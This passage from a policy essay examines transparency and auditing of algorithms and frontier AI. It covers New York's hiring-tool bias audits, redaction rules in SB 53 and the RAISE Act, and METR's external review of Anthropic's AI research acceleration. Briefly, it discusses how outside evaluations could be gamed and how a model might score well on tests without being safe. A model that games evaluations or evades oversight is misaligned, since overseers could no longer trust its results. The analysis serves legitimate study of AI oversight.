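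These orders addressed specific objections to disclosure without accepting a blanket refusal. A burglar can learn little about where officers will be tonight from a prediction of where burglaries were likely last spring. A judge who reads the material privately can test a claim of secrecy without revealing a genuine secret. The Task Force had no legal power to order either the release of old predictions or a private reading.

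The released documents showed that the police had dealt extensively with PredPol, Azavea and KeyStats between January 2015 and June 2016, and had tested their products in the last three months of that period. They also contained some information about the algorithms the department built itself. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, who had filed the request, told The Intercept (2018) that the release would be the public's first chance to learn about the department's use of the technology.

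But the order came 18 months after the request, as long as the Task Force had for its entire job. The city then asked the judge to reconsider parts of the order. The center also went back to court, because the police didn't appear to have searched at all for one category of records, those on how they used the technology.

The other case involved the medical examiner's DNA software, the Forensic Statistical Tool. When a sample contained DNA from several people, the tool estimated how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect were one of them than if the suspect weren't. The laboratory treated the code as proprietary even though the city owned the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defense in a gun case, but barred the defense from sharing it.

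An expert for the defense found that the program sometimes discarded data without notifying its users, in ways that could affect the result. The laboratory defended its software. In October 2017, the month of the Council's hearing on Vacca's bill, Caproni lifted the restriction at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code.

Source code was valuable here because people had written the program's rules by hand. Caproni's original order also let an expert look for faults in the code without making it public. But defendants in other cases could not study the same material until the restriction ended, so confidential review can find a flaw without informing the people it affects.

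### Settling access before a purchase

A city can often avoid such fights over software it buys by settling access in the contract. According to InfoQ, the law professor Frank Pasquale argued that New York had more leverage than its vendors. Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that governments should weigh vendors' commitments to openness alongside their prices and make data-sharing a condition of the contract.

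In 2023 San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that put this idea into practice by sharing standard documents for buying and managing AI. Vendors fill in the coalition's fact sheet to explain what their system is for, what data trained it, how they tested it and when it performs badly. The coalition also offers template contract terms that an agency can use to make a vendor's assurances binding.

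A city has more power to negotiate disclosure before it signs a contract than after. Suppose a city wants license plate readers and a vendor refuses to disclose the readers' error rate at night. Before signing, the city can choose a competitor, or agree to publish only a range if its own staff can see the exact figure. Three years later, with cameras on every main road and officers trained to use them, changing vendors would be expensive, so the company would have little reason to compromise.

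Hundreds of agencies have joined the coalition, and San José has put completed fact sheets in its register of algorithms. But joining commits an agency to very little, and membership figures don't show how many vendors have accepted the contract terms. A small town that buys a standard product from a large software company may have to accept the company's terms or go without the product.

Purchasing rules also don't cover software that an agency writes itself, because there is no vendor to bargain with, and they can miss products that an agency only tests. New York's police tried three companies' products before building their own. A rule that applied only to purchases would not have covered those trials unless the test agreements contained the same terms.

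### What frontier developers may withhold

California's SB 53 partly resembles New York's autumn 2017 draft. It lets a frontier developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

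A safety framework might therefore state that a model is dangerous if it completes a certain number of 40 virology tasks, with the number blacked out and a note that publishing it would endanger public safety. Readers would at least know that a threshold existed and could ask how the number would help anyone make a weapon, whereas Local Law 49 gave New Yorkers no notice that information was being withheld.

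SB 53's duty to explain applies only to redactions, so a developer doesn't have to explain the absence of a number it never wrote down. In its transparency reports, a large developer has to provide only summaries of its risk assessments and their results, so it can leave out an awkward detail without marking the omission. SB 53 also doesn't routinely give state officials the unredacted documents. The attorney general could seek them in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redacted passage mattered.

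Some lawyers worry that a developer's duty to report to the state could conflict with its non-disclosure agreements. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often license other companies' confidential information under such agreements, and that the right to redact covers only published documents. The conflict seems manageable in most cases, because the developer writes its own summaries for the state and can usually describe a risk without revealing a supplier's methods.

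The exemption that keeps those summaries out of California's public records also covers incident reports and reports from employees. In their finding, legislators justified it by saying that disclosure could endanger public safety and interfere with the handling of incidents, and they didn't mention trade secrets. But the exemption covers whole reports, including any parts that could be released safely. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous.

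New York State's RAISE Act will have the same redaction rule, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have given officials much more access. It let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An earlier Senate draft allowed redactions in officials' copies only if federal law justified them, so a company could not have withheld a passage from officials merely because it was a trade secret.

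The 2026 amendments removed that right of access, along with a duty to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul had complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." That criticism is fair of some of the bill, but not of the right of access, which covered one particular document.

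The Department of Financial Services may be able to see some of what developers redact from their public frameworks. The amended act lets the department's new AI office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. This would add little unless developers had to submit the unredacted text, and the act leaves unclear whether the office could require that.

The European Union makes officials mainly responsible for keeping companies' secrets. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, they must protect the trade secrets and source code they receive, secure the data and request only what they strictly need. A provider can't refuse a valid request just because the answer is commercially sensitive. Companies that signed the code of practice agreed not to redact the frameworks and model reports they send to the AI Office, except where national security law requires it. The office can therefore compare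 a company's public summary with the full report, which California officials can't routinely do.

### Secrets that help competitors and secrets that help attackers

The American laws list trade secrets and security together as reasons for redaction, but the two need different treatment. The mix of data used to train a model is valuable to a competitor. Letting an official read about it harms the company only if the information leaks, and its value usually fades as newer models appear. A single leak of a reliable method for getting around a model's safeguards against bioweapons work could do serious harm, and every extra copy, including the government's, is another that could be stolen.

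Many documents mix trade secrets and security-sensitive details with material that is safe to publish. For example, a report on whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus might contain 40 test questions, the model's answers, and its score alongside those of human experts. The developer can publish the number of questions and the scores, but the answers should stay restricted, and perhaps the questions too. Withholding the whole report on security grounds would also let the developer hide a bad score.

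Some redactions are harder to classify. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's 2026 assessment on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, which would hurt Anthropic commercially but might also endanger the public. A developer should at least have to state which kind of harm each redaction is meant to prevent. SB 53's requirement to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction could support such a rule, though "trade secrets and public safety" might currently be accepted as a justification for almost any redaction.

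### Three levels of access

If some information is riskier to disclose than the rest, regulators can show different versions to different people. They could combine three levels of access that already exist in some form.

| Level | What belongs there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Test scores, danger thresholds, and reasons for any redactions | The owner chooses what to leave out |
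| Full report for officials | Commercial secrets, detailed methods and failed tests | Copies can leak, and officials may lack time or expertise |
| Inspection on site | Model weights, dangerous test answers and security plans | Few people can check the work |

For the virus test, the developer would publish its score and the score that would have stopped a release. Officials would receive the scoring method and the results of earlier attempts. Inspectors with the right clearance would read the answers at the company's offices but could not take copies. For New York's child-protection model, residents could see error rates by neighborhood, and the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could receive the model's weights. Auditors could compare the model's scores with confidential case files at the agency.

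Reviewers with more access have to be able to share their conclusions with people who have less, or the most serious findings will stay with the fewest people. An inspector who discovers that a developer left ten failed tests out of its score can't publish the answers to those tests, but should be free to say publicly that the score is misleading. Contracts for confidential reviews need to guarantee that freedom before the work begins, because a company that dislikes the conclusion has an interest in calling it confidential too.

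Someone other than its owner also needs the authority to move information from one level to another. In the DNA case, Judge Caproni first restricted the code to the defense team and later opened it to everyone. In the EU, a company may still dispute what the AI Office can make public. In California, a reader who thinks a developer has blacked out too much can complain to the attorney general, the only one who can sue for a penalty.

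## Bias audits and outside review

Overseers need a way to judge a system as well as access to it. Local Law 144 was the first of New York's algorithm laws to require outsiders to measure how software treats different groups of people, and it prescribed the calculations they had to use. Reviewers of frontier models have no agreed set of calculations, although a few have seen far more of the systems than New York's auditors have.

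### How a bias audit works

An employer first has to find an auditor, and the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, almost anyone who exercises "objective and impartial judgment" qualifies. The exceptions are people who work for the employer or the tool's vendor, who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since employers hire the auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is still responsible for making sure one exists.

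The auditor then needs data, normally records of how the tool treated real applicants. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed records or is using the tool for the first time. The employers needn't be hiring for similar jobs, so a hospital's audit could draw partly on applications to drive delivery vans.

If an auditor has too few records for a statistically significant result, they can use test data instead. The city set no standard for test data and left auditors to decide what counts as significant. The published summary only has to include an explanation of where the data came from.

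For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its members whom the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the equivalent is the share of the group scoring above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

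The employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and each group's rates and ratios.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. The tool in the example advanced 40 women and would have needed to advance 48 to reach 0.8. But the employer could publish the 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with the law. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, but somebody would have to bring a case under them.

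### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the first months of enforcement, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The compliance rate is unknown because the law covers only employers whose tools meet its narrow definition, and nobody outside those companies knows how many do. If the law covered all 391 employers, the 18 reports would mean that just under 5% had complied. The rate would be 9% if it covered half of them, 46% if it covered a tenth (about 39 employers), and 100% if it covered only the 18.

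Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation and listed seven explanations for a missing document. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that it doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor. It might have emailed applicants the notice, or posted its documents where the students didn't find them. Or it might have completed an audit and chosen to keep the results private.

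The 18 employers had posted 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Hiring software may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may not have published them. An employer whose auditor calculates a ratio of 0.67 could reduce the weight of the software score until the law no longer covers the tool, and then publish nothing. We therefore can't infer from the published ratios what other employers found.

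### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. Such software often scores or sorts people, but not always in a way that Local Law 144 covers, so the gap between the two figures is another case of null compliance.

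Most of the audits reported results consistent with the four-fifths rule. The researchers argue that these figures are much less reassuring than they look, partly because they leave some people out.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were 50 men, of whom the tool advanced 20, and 50 women, of whom it advanced 5, the true ratio would be 0.64 (50 of 150 men and 32 of 150 women). The employer has to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool advanced, so readers can't work out how low the ratio might be. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule.

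The city's ban on guessing is defensible because software that infers race from a name makes mistakes. Requiring results for the unknown group as well would be a better remedy, since readers could then at least calculate a range.

Pooling data across employers can hide a problem even when every applicant fills in the form. Suppose a large employer and a small one use the same tool. The large one has 900 male and 900 female applicants, and the tool advances 40% of each. The small one has 100 of each, and the tool advances 30 men and 20 women, which gives the same 0.67 ratio as the earlier example. Across both employers, the tool advances 390 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.97. Because the small employer contributed its records, it can post the 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues complain that the audits often aggregate data opaquely, which makes it hard for readers to detect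 such a problem.

The measure for scoring tools has a different weakness. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But an employer with time for ten interviews will look at the top ten scores, and nine of those might belong to men. A female applicant would learn almost nothing about her chances from the audit, even though it was correct.

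The documents are also hard to use. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some reports were slide presentations, and others were tables embedded in web pages. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results, and one report disappeared before the team could check its data. A job seeker would have to repeat this search for each employer while applying for work. The researchers recommend a public repository, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits, among other changes.

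### The auditors' and employers' side

Auditors have made some of the same criticisms. Several said, both before and after the law took effect, that the calculation isn't a full evaluation of a hiring tool. In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues summarize, auditors described trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose whichever figures looked best. The vendor usually holds the training data and knows how the model works, but the law places its duties on the employer, who may know little more than the auditor does. The city chose employers because it can regulate those within its limits but not a software company in another state.

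The audits also ignore age and disability, where hiring discrimination is an old problem.

Employers have a stronger complaint about legal risk. A low impact ratio isn't proof of discrimination, but a lawyer looking for a case may treat it as a reason to sue, and no federal rule protects an employer who published the figure because the city required it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's penalties have a theoretical maximum of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit can cost much more. An employer with a bad result could therefore sensibly risk the fine rather than publish it.

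The comparison is also one-sided, because no law requires employers to publish the selection rates of their human recruiters. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for the software and asks for a human reviewer may get someone whose own ratio is 0.6. Applicants therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the software or a human reviewer would be fairer, though that isn't a reason to stop auditing software.

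Despite its faults, the law created paid work for auditors and produced 116 sets of results in a roughly common format that researchers could compare and criticize. Nothing similar exists for frontier models, although California came close to requiring outside audits of them.

### How California's audit requirement disappeared

The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the law and listed any failures. The developer would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full version on request. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as employers do in New York.

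In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He did not single out the audits. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favored outside evaluation and suggested legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put a milder audit requirement in a July 2025 version of SB 53 that would not have started until 2030. Legislators removed it in September, shortly before the final vote. Large developers still have to describe how they use outside evaluators, but a company could comply by explaining that it hardly uses them.

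Amendments don't include reasons, so the motive has to be inferred. Technology companies had opposed much of SB 1047, and the new bill needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed the old one. Nobody had agreed on what an auditor of frontier models should check, which was a reasonable argument for waiting, but the 2030 date already allowed time to settle that. New York's hiring law had faced the same problem with a much shorter deadline, and auditors appeared because employers had to hire them. By dropping the date, California also removed a reason for a profession of frontier model auditors to develop.

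### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European code of practice is the closest thing to an audit duty for frontier developers. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need enough access, computing power and time to work properly, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. Developers must send any available reports from the evaluators to the AI Office, or explain why no outsider took part.

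A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. Both exceptions seem reasonable, since few people can test whether a model would help a trained virologist. But the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar and whether evaluators are qualified, much as an employer in New York decides whether its tool is covered. The AI Office can at least question the developer's judgment.

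The code lets the company choose its evaluator and, like SB 1047, doesn't set a universal pass mark. But it calls for more than a New York bias audit, which compares past results. An outside evaluator under the code tries to find out what a model could do in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

No law required the most detailed outside review of a frontier developer so far. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, a developer could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone outside has time to react.

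Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), training compute, headcount and use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as calling its access, which included data on several stages of training and forecasts for a future model, "unprecedented."

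METR's team could track models that the public had never seen. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of the most useful facts was the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A new model may already be speeding up research inside the company while outsiders still treat its predecessor as the state of the art. But METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

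METR's terms had been changing quickly, as its three reviews from that autumn show.

| Review published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1: Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Company data and answers, one interview, and 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October 20: part of the August risk report | The internal version of that report | Could redact it or veto publication |
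| November 5: speed of AI research | Internal data, about 15 interviews and the private risk report | Could redact non-public information |

METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the September review and approved the final text after Anthropic had reviewed it. The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed, but they had seen only the company's own account of the risk.

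By November, METR had won the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. The redactions also became extensive at that point. A report with few redactions can be a sign that the reviewers were given little access to confidential information.

### What METR concluded, and what readers can check

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with an answer that someone can grade. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised METR.

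Readers can examine only one part of the evidence, a combined benchmark score that is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR's main analysis found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include or how to combine the benchmarks. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

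METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no settled view either. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A speedup that large is hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress, unless much of the time is spent on things that faster work can't shorten, such as waiting for a training run.

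A range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to support a firm conclusion on its own, but METR also relied on other evidence, most of which readers can't see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

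Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, according to Brinsa, partly because the details were commercially sensitive. That reason has some merit, as does the concern about speeding up other developers. But together they would justify withholding nearly any useful evidence on the subject, and Anthropic alone decided how much to withhold on those grounds.

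METR disclosed other weak points in the arrangement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

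### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's statements about its own acceleration. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too loosely framed to show much about the level of risk.

The August risk report gave METR something more definite to check. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compared this with the private version, which METR had been allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one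 of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

The public statement that the figure was below 2 was accurate by three hundredths, but it could have led a reader to think Anthropic was further from 2 than it was. METR thought that calling the figure roughly 2 would have been more informative.

The number mattered because Anthropic had tied a commitment to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a two-part test in the company's safety framework. Progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed this early-warning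 threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold soon, so the sequence doesn't prove that METR's review changed the company's mind. Still, the case shows that outside reviewers can do something a ban on false statements can't. California would have had trouble suing over a sentence that was literally true, but METR could criticize the sentence because the reviewers had both versions.

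### Independence and levels of assurance

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company, and it promised METR "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge doesn't settle who chooses them or what they may publish.

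The ban on equity resembles New York's rule for bias auditors and has the same limitation, since an auditor with no shares in a client may still want to be hired again next year. METR avoided that problem by taking no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to return for another review.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests one way to loosen such ties. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less, according to Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors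 and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Random assignment would make little difference for frontier AI while only a handful of groups can do the audits. A common fund would be easier to copy, and so would a rule that a regulator, not the company, decides whether an evaluator keeps its access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that auditing has a more basic problem, because an auditor needs a clear claim to check and a settled method for checking it, and neither exists for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Pollution auditors could measure the gas coming out of a chimney, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for a model's intentions, and good test results may only show that the model has learned to do well on tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to make their evidence public, so that more people can argue about what it means and standards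 can develop.

Anthropic responds that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so trusted outsiders should read it and publish reasoned conclusions. Both positions have merit, but METR's November assessment raises a problem for Anthropic's. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful in such cases. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the company and read the full report, which would at least provide a second opinion.

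In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on a four-level scale by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, because nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two.

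Such grades would help readers because "independent" now describes very different kinds of work. METR's September review had ten days of model access and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, while the November team had eleven weeks and could question staff. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. A New York bias audit would rank low on any such scale, since the auditor may never see the model. A grade would have to reflect what a company refused as well as what it provided. Otherwise, Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power and keep the same grade.

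## Enforcement, staff and penalties

Requiring employers to publish audits changes little unless somebody acts when the results are bad or an employer doesn't publish. In New York, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handles this for hiring software, along with licensing businesses and enforcing rules such as those on paid sick leave. The department acknowledges that its technical expertise is limited, and it has an arrangement with the city's technology office for help evaluating tools.

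### From a complaint to a fine

A job applicant who thinks an employer has broken Local Law 144 can complain through the department's website or by calling 311, the city's helpline. The department should then find out whether the employer uses a covered tool, whether an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and whether the employer posted the results and notified candidates. If it finds a violation, it can seek a fine before the city's administrative tribunal. Complaints that a tool discriminated go to the City Commission on Human Rights.

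The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of using a tool without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost an employer as much as $44,000 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29). Each failure to notify a candidate is also a violation, which could make the total much higher for an employer with hundreds of applicants.

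Fines of that size might worry a mid-sized company that expected to pay them, but enforcement usually starts with a complaint, and applicants seldom know enough to make one. A rejection email looks the same whether a recruiter or a program made the decision. An applicant who suspects a program would still need to know how much weight the employer gave its score, because the law might not apply if the score counted for little.

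Applicants learn about a tool mainly from the notice that the law requires, so the people best placed to complain are those who applied to employers already obeying part of the law. An employer that posts neither a notice nor an audit gives applicants no reason to suspect anything. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, because the fine goes to the city and the job has probably gone to somebody else. *Null Compliance* had already warned policymakers in 2024 about the limits of relying on the people affected by a system to hold its users accountable.

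### The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit

On December 2, 2025, the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the law's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The low number could mean that nearly every employer was complying, and the department told the auditors it had no evidence of widespread violations. The auditors called 311 themselves to test another explanation.

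DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, and the website had no explicit instructions for making one.

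The test consisted of only 12 calls, three of which went to the right place, according to a technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. With so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even at 43%, the number of complaints would be a poor guide to how many people had tried to complain, let alone how many employers had broken the law.

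The auditors also re-examined 32 companies in which the department had found one problem, and they found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The violations were unconfirmed, and one company could account for several of them, but a difference in strictness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it or consult the technology office.

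The 32 companies should also have been the easy cases, because they came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified employers with published bias audits. A review of those employers can find a bad audit but will miss any employer that failed to publish a required one, which is the problem of null compliance.

To look for such employers, the auditors searched recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for companies that might be selling or using covered tools. A lawsuit over a screening program, for instance, may name both the vendor and its customers. The department could legally follow such leads without waiting for a complaint, but rarely did.

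### What the department agreed to change

The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training and a system for tracking each complaint until it is closed. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations. Demonstrations could be especially useful, because watching how a recruiter uses a score could help an investigator judge whether the law applies.

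The department declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some. It cited a lack of resources. That is a real constraint, since investigators may need weeks to establish how one employer weighs its scores, and the fine may start at $500. But the department had been receiving about one complaint a year, and most of the changes it accepted will help only after a complaint arrives.

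Compliance vendors nevertheless predicted much stricter enforcement in 2026. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) told employers that had treated the law as optional that this would change that year. RiskTemplate sells compliance products, so it has an interest in saying so. In late August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet and cited no fines from that year, although it warned employers that this could change quickly.

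Council member Julie Won introduced a bill in May 2026 to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. Hoodline reports that the office would run an online complaint portal, carry out public outreach and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties. The bill had seven sponsors when it went to committee. A dedicated portal would avoid the helpline's routing problems, and more applicants might learn through outreach that the law exists. However, applicants would not learn from either one that software had produced the score behind their own rejection.

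### Who oversees the city's own software

A separate group of officials oversees the algorithms that city agencies use. De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer by executive order in 2019, so Adams could abolish it in 2022 without a vote of the City Council. The officer had helped agencies with policy and collected their reports. These duties moved to the new Office of Technology and Innovation, which now manages the annual reports under Executive Order 3 of 2022 (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026). Agencies still had to report because Local Law 35 required it.

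Moving the work to the technology office had some advantages, since the office has engineers and already deals with agencies' computer systems. But the office also builds and promotes software for the city, so it may have to criticize projects it supports.

In October 2023 the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. Two years later a spokesperson said the city had "addressed" 35 of them, but Route Fifty could not determine which ones it had finished. The latest progress report at the time was from October 2024. The New York City Council complained that agencies could choose whether to follow the plan's principles and that nobody could enforce them.

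The MyCity chatbot shows how little protection such a plan gives. The city announced the chatbot, which was meant to answer business owners' questions, on the same day as the plan. The chatbot advised some owners to break the law. It stayed in use until Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and got rid of it in 2026. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) puts its cost at $500,000. An independent office could have tested the chatbot before its release or investigated complaints about its answers.

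The GUARD Act's Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to do both. A law created it, so a mayor cannot abolish it by executive order as Adams did with the algorithms officer. Its standards, which are to cover fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation, will bind agencies, which the AI Action Plan does not. The office also has the power to investigate complaints from the public. State Comptroller DiNapoli had again criticized the lack of a formal city process for public concerns about AI, in comments to City & State in 2026. The office has authority only over city agencies, so it would not take over the enforcement of Local Law 144 against private employers.

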